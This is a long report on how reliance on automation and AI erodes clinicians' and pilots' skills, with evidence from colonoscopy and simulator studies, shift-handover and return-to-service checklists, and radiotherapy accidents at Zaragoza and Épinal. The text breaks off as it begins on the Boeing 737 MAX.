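The pilots were good at noticing that something was odd but worse at working out what it was before it affected the flight. The airspeed failure resembled the one that began the Air France 447 accident. Fourteen of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots set off the warning four or more times.

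These results do not prove that automation caused the errors. Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier and had no comparison group who had flown without automation. The navigation tasks may also have been harder than the hand flying. When instruments failed, some pilots may have been waiting for a warning that had always come before, which would be a problem of trust more than of lost skill.

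One finding suggests how thinking skills might fade. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. When the flight management system was navigating, 20% of their thoughts were about something else, compared with 5% when the pilots did the navigating. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more trouble with the airspeed failure. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots keep these skills if they follow the computer's work closely and lose them if they don't. This is plausible, but easily distracted pilots might also have done worse on the day simply because they were distracted.

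### Recent practice and fine control

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that manual flying skills erode. They tested 126 pilots from one European airline, which chose them at random, so the sample was not made up of confident volunteers. Each pilot flew an approach by hand in a simulator, without the autopilot or flight director, and the researchers measured how far the aircraft strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots strayed further than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted a pilot's precision better than total flying hours or years since flight school.

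The pilots' backgrounds help to separate the effects of practice and age. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same flights, reports that short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each in the previous month and long-haul pilots two to four. The short-haul captains had left flight school 18 years earlier on average, and the long-haul first officers only 12. However, the two groups flew different aircraft. Airbus designed the short-haul A320 and the long-haul A340 to handle alike, but the A340 is much heavier, which may explain part of the difference.

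In an earlier paper from the same research group, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Seven of the captains (26%) exceeded the deviation that a licensing test allows, compared with two of the first officers (7%). Both groups had four simulator sessions a year, so the researchers attributed the difference mainly to everyday flying. But the content of the sessions may also have contributed, because the captains' last two had focused on decision-making and the first officers' on hand flying.

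The American and European results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Casner and colleagues counted large errors, such as a course needle at the end of its scale, while the European researchers measured small deviations. A pilot can become less precise and still stay within safe limits, as 20 of the 27 captains did. Casner and colleagues also described their pilots as rusty and recommended some extra practice. For a hospital, this means a well-learned hand skill will probably still be usable after a period of disuse, but may no longer be precise enough for a task with little margin for error, such as stitching a small artery.

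People are poor judges of how much their own skills have declined. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments. They performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence, although they had rated their own skills more highly.

A supervisor who has been away may need to relearn the machine first. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US aviation regulator, eight pilots who were flying regularly and 16 who had been away for six to 24 months flew the same simulated trip. Those who had been away seemed to have forgotten more about the flight management system and autopilot than about normal flight profiles or local terrain. The groups were small, and half of all the pilots had trouble programming a holding pattern, regardless of how recently they had flown. A nurse returning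 from a year's leave may similarly remember how to treat low blood sugar but not what the pump does after a restart.

### Doctors who search for growths with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer.

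Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using polyp-marking AI in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. They analysed 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

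The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) ≈ 0.0229

or about 2.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 6.0, so it runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. (Budzyń and colleagues, using unrounded figures, give 1.6 to 10.5.) Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the loss could be anything from slight to more than a third of the doctors' original rate.

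Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The patients also differed between the periods. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall in detection after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou (2025) thought this probably left some differences between the patients unaccounted for. Her commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also pointed out that these doctors' detection rate was already low compared with the American target of 35%.

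The rate also fell more among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose change from 25.2% to 22.4% could be due to chance. It fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. Unusually high rates tend to drop towards the average when measured again, so part of this fall may be unrelated to AI.

The most puzzling figure is the 25.3% detection rate with the AI on. It was higher than the doctors' rate on days without AI, but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that trials comparing examinations with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because using the AI has already made the doctors worse without it. Alternatively, something else, such as the extra workload or the change in patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The study cannot show which explanation is right. Even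 if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may still have been able to find the growths but paid less attention on days without it.

### Later tests for the same loss

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. The main later test, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such evidence. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they do not need a laboratory result.

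| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of up to about five points, so it does not rule out a smaller loss than the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have come to rely on it, in which case little loss of skill would be expected.

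The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the loss may disappear once the AI has gone. That is reassuring for a hospital that plans to give up its AI, but much less so for one whose AI might fail unexpectedly during routine use, which is closer to the Polish situation.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who began with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and those who began with low rates showed no significant change. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. Doctors also found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without the AI, a difference that an overall detection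 rate would not reveal. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, suggests that the AI's markings may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones.

### The benefit beside the possible loss

Patients may be better off with AI even if it weakens unaided skill. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a study of about 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. The health service gave AI devices to 42 randomly selected facilities and compared them with 97 others. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where it was not.

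Doctors improved whatever their starting adenoma detection rate. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that among doctors who started below 40%, 55% reached that rate at facilities with AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. The researchers did not know which examinations had used the device, and they found no significant difference in the number of cancers detected. They did not test how well doctors performed without AI, and described the risk of deskilling as undetermined. A quarter of the 124 doctors they surveyed worried about relying on AI too much. The health service has since decided to buy devices for all its facilities, so a later study will have to create its own comparison, for instance by switching the AI off on random days.

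A rough calculation helps to weigh the two effects. Suppose AI raises detection by 5 points whenever it is on, and leaves doctors 6 points worse than before whenever it is off. If it is off for a share f of examinations, the average gain is

5 × (1 − f) − 6 × f

If the AI is off for 2% of examinations (f = 0.02), as might happen with occasional breakdowns, patients gain about 4.8 points on average. The gain disappears only when the AI is off for 5/11 of examinations (about 45%). This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because its inputs come from two countries with very different detection rates, and the Polish figures alone show no gain from AI.

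The calculation favors AI partly because a missed adenoma usually does no immediate harm, and a worried doctor can repeat the examination. It would be much less favorable for a ventilator or a surgical robot, where a patient can die if a clinician fails to take over even once.

Some lost skills also stop mattering. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, and it concerns complications that surgeons learned to treat another way. A hospital can use its list of machine failures to check which skills still matter. It should protect any skill that someone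 at the bedside would need before help could arrive, or would need to recognise that the machine was wrong. It can let other skills fade.

### Comparing the remedies

Staff can practise by working without the machine at set times, using a simulator, or judging each case before seeing the machine's output.

| Remedy | What people practise | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without the machine | The whole task, under real conditions | Pilots with more recent practice fly more precisely | The patient loses the machine's help |
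| Simulator sessions | Rare faults and takeovers | Mixed; the content of the session seems to matter | Staff learn to expect the usual faults |
| First reads before the AI output | Interpreting ordinary cases | None of the pilot or colonoscopy studies tested it | Takes as long as working alone |

Scheduled work without the machine has the best evidence, but that evidence is mostly about hand skills and mostly from pilots. The European researchers suggested letting long-haul crews also fly short-haul routes. The same approach may not work for doctors. In the Polish study, the AI was off for nearly half of the examinations after its introduction (648 of 1,382), and detection without it still fell. If AI caused that fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Unaided work might help more if doctors get feedback on what they missed, but the study did not test this.

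Practice also has to switch off the automation that normally does the task being practised. Most of the pilots Casner and colleagues studied sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. This practises manual control, but the flight director still calculates where to point the nose, and the researchers doubted that flying this way keeps instrument scanning sharp. Similarly, a nurse who types in a dose that the pump has recommended is not practising how to choose one.

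People also avoid practice that might get them into trouble. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid hand flying on real flights because they do not want to set off alerts in the airline's data monitoring. A hospital that schedules work without automation should therefore keep the results out of disciplinary files. It should also have a colleague ready to step in if the patient is at risk.

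Simulators are the safest place to practise rare emergencies, and Casner and colleagues cited good evidence that even computer-based ones can maintain thinking skills. But holding sessions is not enough. In their study, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in regular training handled the failures no better than those who had not, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few faults. Sessions should vary the fault and give no warning of it.

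First reads turn ordinary work into practice. A radiologist who writes down an opinion before seeing the AI's has done the whole task, and finds out at once where the two disagree. The AI can be wrong, so the opinion should also be compared with the laboratory result or the patient's later course. First reads suit still images, but not a colonoscopy, where the AI marks the picture as the doctor looks. For continuous tasks, the nearest equivalent is to predict the machine's next step. Airlines already expect pilots to estimate for themselves where to begin a descent and compare that with the computer's answer. Casner and colleagues recommended more of this active monitoring, but questioned whether people can keep it up with a system that rarely fails.

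No study here establishes how often people need to practise. The 1971 experiment found a clear loss of thinking skills after four months, so a gap of three months is a reasonable upper limit to begin with. For nurses who supervise the self-adjusting insulin pump in York's guidance, a first schedule might be:

- every three months, choose doses for a recorded patient with the pump's recommendations hidden, then compare them with the pump's doses and with what happened to the patient
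- every six months, take over from the pump in a simulator, with a different unannounced fault each time
- after three months away from the pump, review its modes, alarms and recent software changes before supervising it again

The hospital should then adjust the schedule based on the nurses' results. If most choose safe doses after three months, it can try a longer gap, but if many do not, it needs a shorter one.

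### How long it takes to detect a loss

A hospital might hope to skip the schedule and simply watch each doctor's results for a decline. For most skills this is too slow. The number of examinations needed in each period, before and after, is approximately

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the average of the two detection rates and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, known as 80% power. For a fall from 28% to 22%, p is 0.25 and d is 0.06, so

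n = 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 7.84 / 0.0036 ≈ 817

or about 820 examinations in each period. The 19 Polish doctors did 795 between them in the three months before AI, which is about 14 a month each. At that rate, one doctor would take almost five years to complete each period. With 100 examinations per period, the hospital could reliably detect only a collapse from 28% to about 12%.

Detecting smaller changes takes far more data. Pedersen and colleagues designed the Norwegian trial to detect a change from 30% to 35%, which requires about 1,380 examinations per phase according to the formula. They planned for 688 per phase in each experience group, enough to detect such a change only about half the time.

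Pooling a department's results makes the task manageable, since the 19 doctors together would reach 820 examinations in just over three months. If the patients and workload have not changed, the pooled results can show that the department's unaided detection has fallen, but not which doctors are responsible. To assess one doctor, the hospital needs cases whose findings it already knows, such as recorded examinations or planted faults.

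## Handing a machine over at shift change and after repair

Even a practised supervisor can struggle with a machine that someone else set up. Hospital machines pass from one nurse to the next at every change of shift, and from an engineer to the clinic after every repair or update. Each time, the person handing over the machine knows things that its screen may not show.

### What the next person cannot see

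A nurse who takes over the self-adjusting insulin pump in York's guidance after a night shift can read its mode, target and current dose from the screen. But the screen may not show that the night nurse silenced a sensor alarm, saw the sensor read too high at midnight and then recover, or overrode two doses because the patient had stopped eating. The second mate on Strauch's cruise ship lacked similar information about the changed turn limit.

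A handover has to cover the machine's mode and settings, any overrides, any silenced or altered alarms, and any recent faults, including those that cleared by themselves. It should also give the reasons, because an unexplained override looks like a mistake and the next nurse may undo it.

It is easy to leave the next expected event out of a handover. Suppose the patient's tube feed stops at eight o'clock and the pump should then reduce the insulin. If it hasn't done so by five past eight, a nurse who knows about the change can tell that something is wrong without waiting for an alarm, and has more time to prepare to take over.

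Interviews with haemodialysis staff show how such facts go missing. Haemodialysis machines clean the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. For *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units* (2025), Fernandes, Araújo and colleagues interviewed six nurses and 38 nursing technicians at six clinics in Ceará, Brazil. Most technicians handed over patient by patient, and some passed on machine settings such as session length and how fast the machine should remove fluid. The nurses, who might have about 40 patients each, relied on a report book and discussed only the priorities.

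One technician recalled that nobody had told the colleague on the previous day's second shift that a patient was to have no heparin. Heparin stops blood from clotting in the machine's tubing, but staff withhold it from patients who are bleeding. A technician who hasn't been told might give the drug or fail to watch the tubing for clots. The technician who recalled this did not mention any harm to the patient.

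Staff blamed busy shifts, late arrivals, colleagues in a hurry to leave and the lack of a standard list. Some also thought they could leave out details because they had known the same patients for so long. Leaving out things that never change is reasonable, but the habit leads staff to miss exceptions. Forty of the 44 rated communication in their team as good or excellent, so a clinic that asked only for a rating would have missed these problems.

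Two of the clinics had put a sign at each bedside listing the patient's drugs and risks, and one technician described a tag reading "no heparin". A tag like this works even when the outgoing technician forgets to mention the order, as long as someone removes it when the order changes.

Written information matters more as handovers multiply. Ryan, McHugh and colleagues (2024), in *Daily handover in surgery*, cite earlier work in which each surgical patient went through an average of 15 handovers in three days. If each handover passed on a particular fact 95% of the time, and nobody recovered it once it was lost, the chance of its surviving all 15 would be

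0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

or less than half. A note on the machine avoids this because every new nurse reads the original.

### Giving the handover a structure

The best-known study of structured handovers is the I-PASS study, which Starmer and colleagues published in 2014 as *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*. I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the person taking over summarises what they have heard so that the person handing over can correct it.

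Nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada introduced the method for junior doctors, along with training, a written handover document, and observation and feedback by senior doctors. The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from six-month periods before and after the change. Physicians classified the suspected errors without knowing which period each case came from.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
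|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that could not have been prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods. The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so other improvements may have contributed. However, unpreventable harm hardly changed, which suggests that the later patients were not simply less ill. Errors fell significantly in six of the nine hospitals when each was analysed separately, so the program may not work equally well everywhere.

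I-PASS combined several changes, so the study cannot show which of them helped. The study also looked at doctors handing over patients, not nurses handing over machines. *Desirable Features of an Interdisciplinary Handoff* (Sule, Caputo and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 95 articles on nursing handovers that found very little research into which practices work best. This is a serious gap because nurses supervise most of the machines on a ward.

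In a smaller study, *Improving Handoffs Between Operating Room and Pediatric Intensive Care Teams*, Malenka, Nett and colleagues (2018) introduced a checklist for children arriving from surgery. Staff began the spoken report only after they had connected the child to the unit's monitors, dealt with anything urgent and agreed that they were ready. An observer recorded which items were discussed in 29 handovers before the change and 23 after it. The share of items discussed rose from 56% to 81%. Handovers took about a minute and a half longer, but that difference could be due to chance.

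The patients did not have significantly less pain or get their antibiotics sooner, though 52 handovers were too few to detect a modest benefit. The observer also recorded only whether staff mentioned an item, not whether what they said was correct. This is a large omission when staff hand over a machine, because a nurse can confidently read out a dose in the wrong units.

Most of the other evidence is weaker than the I-PASS study. Ryan and colleagues reviewed 41 studies of surgical shift handovers, of which 38 compared results before and after a change and only two were randomised. The studies scored an average of 53% on a scale of research quality. Seven of the 12 patient outcomes improved significantly, but hospitals tend to publish projects that succeeded.

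Sule and colleagues recommended putting the handover document inside the electronic patient record, with a live feed of results and drugs. For a connected pump, this could save the nurse from copying settings by hand. The feed would not include the reason for an override. If it carries the doctor's order instead of the rate the pump is delivering, it will also hide any difference between the two.

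### Whether handovers themselves do harm

If handovers lose information, a hospital might try to have fewer of them. Studies of anaesthetists, who look after a patient and several machines at once during surgery, conflict on whether this helps.

Jones and colleagues (2018) studied the records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario, Canada. In 5,941 of the operations, one anaesthetist handed over completely to another. Within 30 days, 44% of these patients had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients and operations, the gap was 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 9.1).

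Meersch and colleagues (2022) then tested this in a randomised trial, HandiCAP, at 12 German hospitals. They assigned 1,817 seriously ill adults having long operations either to a complete handover between anaesthetists or to the same anaesthetist throughout. In the handover group, 30% of patients died, were readmitted or had a serious complication, compared with 33% in the other group. The rate was 2.5 percentage points lower with handovers, with a confidence interval from 6.8 points lower to 1.9 points higher.

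The two intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the conflict. The most likely explanation is that handovers happen more often in operations that are already going badly. Heavy bleeding, for example, prolongs an operation and makes it more likely to continue past the end of a shift. Adjustment removed more than half of the 15-point gap in Ontario, and problems that were not recorded could account for much of the rest. Randomisation prevents this problem because chance decides who has a handover.

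The settings also differed. Anaesthetists in the trial knew that researchers were studying their handovers and may have taken more care, although none of the hospitals used a standard handover procedure. A fresh anaesthetist may also notice things that a tired one no longer sees, which would partly make up for the information lost in the handover.

The trial is better evidence on whether handovers cause harm, and it gives a hospital no reason to keep tired staff at work to avoid a handover. But it provides little evidence about a ward at night. An anaesthetist who takes over in an operating theatre can watch one patient's monitors continuously and joins a surgical team that already knows the case. A nurse who takes over several pumps has less help and less time to find out what a colleague forgot to mention.

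### A checklist for shift change

The two nurses should go through this list beside the machine.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Deal with anything urgent before talking | Evidence: part of the intensive care checklist that made handovers more complete |
| 2. Describe the patient's condition and the tasks still to do | Evidence: part of I-PASS |
| 3. Read the mode, settings and units from the screen together, and compare them with the order | Judgement, supported by accidents |
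| 4. Check that the machine is doing what the screen shows, for instance from the volume left in the syringe | Judgement, supported by the dexmedetomidine overdose |
| 5. Report overrides, silenced or altered alarms and recent faults, with reasons | Judgement, supported by accidents |
| 6. Name the next expected event and what to do if it does not happen | Contingency planning is part of I-PASS; applying it to machines is judgement |
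| 7. Have the incoming nurse repeat the main points back | Evidence: part of I-PASS |
| 8. Both sign, with the time | Judgement |

"Evidence" here means that the step was part of a package that worked, not that anyone tested it separately. Step 4 is the test to do first if time is short, because a wrong delivery rate can harm the patient within minutes.

A nurse with 40 patients cannot go through the full list at every bed, so it should be reserved for machines whose failure could cause harm before the next routine check. For other machines, a bedside tag noting exceptions and a quick look at the settings may have to be enough.

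### The accelerator at Zaragoza

When an engineer hands a machine back after a repair, its settings may be wrong, and a nurse or operator may have no way of checking them. This happened in December 1990 with a linear accelerator, a machine that treats cancer with beams of X-rays or electrons, at the Hospital Clínico Universitario in Zaragoza, Spain. Doctors choose the energy of the electrons, measured in millions of electronvolts (MeV), according to the depth of the tumour.

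Spain's nuclear safety regulator reconstructed the events in CSN's *Informe sobre el accidente ocurrido en el acelerador lineal* (1991).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 December | The accelerator stops producing an electron beam. Staff tell a technician from the maintenance company, General Electric-CGR, who is servicing a machine next door. |
| 7 December | After the technician's repair, the energy meter reads 36 MeV whichever energy the staff select. They conclude that the needle is stuck. |
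| 10 December | Treatments resume. The hospital's physicists later say they knew nothing about the fault. |
| 20 December | An operator mentions the meter to the head of radiation protection, and the hospital stops treatments. |
| 21 December | A measurement confirms that the electrons always come out at 36 MeV. |

The original fault was a short circuit in the control system for the magnets that steered the beam. Full current flowed through the magnets all the time, so they bent the beam too far and it missed its path. The technician did not find the short circuit. Raising the energy of the electrons brought the beam back, because magnets bend the path of faster electrons less.

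A second set of magnets swept the beam from side to side to spread the dose evenly, and their current still matched the energy the staff had selected. That current was too weak to spread 36 MeV electrons, so the beam was concentrated in the middle of the treatment area. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction* reports that patients received about nine times the intended dose when staff selected 7 MeV. The excess was smaller at higher energy settings.

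The hospital treated 27 patients with the faulty electron beam. According to the IAEA, 15 of them died from the overexposure, most within a year, and radiation was a major contributing factor in two more deaths.

The meter correctly showed that the current in the steering magnets was stuck at its maximum, while the selection keys showed only what the staff had requested. When a display of the requested setting disagrees with a measurement, staff should trust neither until someone has taken an independent measurement.

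The staff's explanation was plausible, since needles do stick. But even if they had been 95% sure of it, the remaining 5% would have meant 27 × 0.05 = 1.35 expected overdoses among the 27 patients, compared with a short delay to take a measurement. Once the radiation protection service knew about the meter, the hospital had its answer by the next day.

Patients' symptoms were a late warning. *Accidental overirradiation syndrome*, a 1993 report on the accident, describes a delay between the irradiation and the first symptoms, even at these doses. Doctors began to connect some patients' discomfort with the machine only when they learned about the meter.

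CSN counted four licensed operators, five licensed supervisors and a radiation protection service at the hospital, but the information did not reach them. Staff noted the breakdown in the diary of patients treated but did not enter it that day in the machine's operating log, where the rules required it. A CSN inspector who visited on 20 December, while the accelerator was still treating patients, found no fault recorded in the log, and those in charge said there had been none. The hospital's own maintenance department first heard of the breakdown on 2 January.

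The machine's second return to service was much more careful. The company overhauled it and reported on whether it met its specifications. The hospital's physicists checked and certified it, and CSN reviewed the calibration results and inspected the installation before allowing treatments to restart on 1 February 1991. *Leçons tirées de l'accident d'un accélérateur linéaire de l'hôpital de Saragosse*, a 2009 history of the Spanish rules, describes how the accident sped up changes in the law on protecting patients from radiation.

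In *Prevention of Accidental Exposures to Patients Undergoing Radiation Therapy*, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) draws on the accident to recommend a written policy that staff notify the physicist after a repair and wait for clearance before treating anyone. In 2009 ICRP added that notifying physicists of repairs was even more important with newer technology.

### Tests that look normal except for one reading

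Testing a machine does not help if staff respond to an odd result by adjusting the machine instead of finding the cause. After a power cut at a Polish hospital in 2001, staff restarted an accelerator and completed some tests. The only sign of trouble was a low dose-rate reading, so they raised the limit on the current that feeds the beam. According to the IAEA, a faulty fuse had made the monitor read low while the real dose rate was far too high, and a broken diode had disabled the interlock that should have stopped the machine. Five patients suffered radiation injuries, and a physicist measured the dose only after the last of them had been treated.

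At Zaragoza and in Poland, someone compensated for a symptom without knowing its cause. The person returning a machine should therefore have to state what caused the fault. A physicist who hears only that "the beam is back" does not know what to test.

New software can create the same danger even when the machine has no fault. Staff at a British hospital had long corrected radiation doses by hand when the patient was at a non-standard distance from the source. In 1982 the hospital began using a planning program that already made this correction, but staff kept making it by hand too. ICRP reports that the mistake went unnoticed for eight years and affected 1,045 patients, some of whom received up to 30% too little radiation. In 492 of them the cancer returned at the treated site, probably because of the low dose.

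The program's calculations were correct, so testing it alone might have found nothing wrong. The hospital needed to test the whole procedure, with the usual staff planning a treatment at a non-standard distance and a physicist measuring the resulting dose. A notice about the changed software would have helped, but only a test like this would have shown whether staff had changed their practice.

### A checklist for return to service

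The machine should carry an "out of use" label until the last person has signed.

| Step | Who signs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the fault in the machine's own log and tell the physicist or clinical engineer | The supervisor who found it | Zaragoza |
| 2. State the cause, the repair and every setting changed; if the cause is unknown, say so | The engineer who did the work | Zaragoza and Poland |
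| 3. Measure the output with a separate instrument, at each setting that patients will receive | Medical physicist for radiation; for other machines, a clinical engineer who did not do the repair | Zaragoza and Poland; ICRP recommends clearance by a physicist |
| 4. Provoke the alarms and interlocks to check that they work | The same person as in step 3 | Poland, with some judgement |
| 5. After a software change, have the usual staff run a case with a known answer | The same person, with a clinician | The British planning error |
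| 6. Compare every display with the measurements, and return the machine to the engineer if any mismatch remains unexplained | The same person | Zaragoza and Poland |
| 7. Accept the machine and tell the next shift what has changed | The senior clinician on duty | Judgement |

Step 3 is the first test because an output error affects every patient. For an accelerator, this test measures the dose and energy of each beam in clinical use. For an infusion pump, it involves running fluid into a measuring cylinder at a low and a high rate and comparing the volume collected with the volume displayed.

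The evidence for these steps comes from accident investigations, not from trials. An investigation can show that a missing check let a fault reach patients, but not how many faults the check would catch in ordinary use or how much treatment time it would take. A hospital can reasonably shorten the list after a trivial repair, such as replacing a wheel. The physicist or clinical engineer should make that decision after reading step 2, because an engineer who has misunderstood a fault will misjudge which tests are needed.

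The rule is hardest to keep at night, when there may be nobody in the building qualified to sign. An accelerator can stay out of use until morning, but a ventilator may have to go back into use sooner, so the hospital needs a tested spare, or someone on call who can do steps 3 and 4 before a patient depends on the repaired machine.

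## Telling clinicians what a machine does and what has changed

A machine can pass every test after an update and still harm patients if its users do not know what has changed. In the British planning error, staff went on correcting radiation doses by hand after new software had made the correction harmful. At Épinal, in eastern France, a change in 2004 required radiotherapy operators to do something new, and some learned it wrongly.

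### The accident at Épinal

The hospital used wedges to shape the radiation beam and protect the rectum and bladder during prostate cancer treatment. A static wedge is a piece of metal in the beam. With a dynamic wedge, the machine gets a similar effect by moving a shutter during the treatment. In May 2004 the department switched from static to dynamic wedges to make fuller use of planning software it had installed in 2000. The switch required operators to change the settings the software used to calculate the amount of radiation, but for some patients they did not. The software therefore calculated those patients' radiation for a different kind of wedge from the one used in their treatment, and Bourguignon (2021) puts the resulting overdose at 20 to 30%.

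*Enquête sur l'accident de radiothérapie d'Epinal*, a report by two government inspectors (Wack and Lalande, 2007), traces how the operators learned the new method. Two operators each received an individual demonstration, one correct and the other containing a mistake. One then taught two colleagues and the other taught three, and all five repeated what they had been taught. Seven people therefore used the new method, and three or four of them had the wrong version, depending on whether the operator who was shown the mistake taught two colleagues or three. The operators had no guide in French suited to their daily work.

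The department had previously run two independent checks on the dose: a separate calculation of the monitor units, which measure an accelerator's output, and a measurement of the radiation that reached the patient. Neither check worked with dynamic wedges unless someone adapted it, and the department switched to dynamic wedges without the checks. The hospital's only physicist also covered a private clinic. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L’éthique médicale en question au procès des surirradiés d’Épinal*, he told the court that he developed the safety software in his own time and could not spend his nights on it. That explains the delay, but the inspectors found no urgent reason for the switch, so the department could have kept the static wedges until the checks were ready.

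Wack and Lalande concluded that the operators were not to blame. They had done what they were taught, and had no written reference or dose check that could have shown them the mistake. This was a use error, in which using a device gives an unintended result although the device has not malfunctioned. The inspectors attributed the accident to the person in charge of quality assurance, who had neglected basic rules such as confirming doses and checking that staff were adequately trained. They also found that the department's organisation had failed to catch the lapse, and that the old software could not prevent this kind of error.

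As with the British planning error, a test case run by the usual staff would probably have exposed the problem, because the seven operators would have produced two different doses for the same patient.

The hospital was also slow to tell people outside the department. From January 2005, patients with symptoms went to family doctors and then to gastroenterologists, who did not know about the overdose. Some patients faced examinations that were unnecessary, or unsafe for people with their injuries. Doctors gave them the usual treatments for radiation damage to the rectum, which were too weak for injuries this severe. A radiotherapist and the physicist found the error in the summer of 2005, but the hospital told only seven of the 23 patients that year. Hospitals have to tell the clinicians who treat the consequences of a harmful change, as well as those who operate the machine.

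Accounts of Épinal give very different numbers of patients because investigators later found other dose errors at the hospital. The table combines the inspectors' figures with later ones from ASN, the French nuclear safety authority.

| Group | Patients | Cause | Excess dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accident of May 2004 to August 2005 | 23 in the inspectors' report, 24 in later counts | Wrong settings for dynamic wedges | 20 to 30% |
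| Other prostate patients with rectal inflammation, 2002 to 2006 | 44 | Not established by the inspectors | Not established |
| Patients treated from October 2000 to October 2006 | 409 | Dose calculations left out the radiation from images taken to check the patient's position | 8 to 10% |
| Patients treated from 1989 to 2000 | About 300 | Wrong settings in planning software written at the hospital | More than 7% |

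The 44 patients have a separate row because the department had treated them under a different protocol, as IRSN, the French radiation protection institute, pointed out. Some of them may also be among the 409, so adding the rows together could count them twice. ASN attributes ten deaths to complications of the wedge error and two to each of the other dose errors. It also reports that the hospital treated 99 patients under the new protocol, so about three-quarters were unaffected by the wedge error, which might have been noticed sooner if it had affected everyone.

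### What Boeing did not tell pilots

Aviation has had a similar failure, even though pilots train on a specific aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. It activated on a high reading from just one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilots countered it and the reading stayed high, it pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

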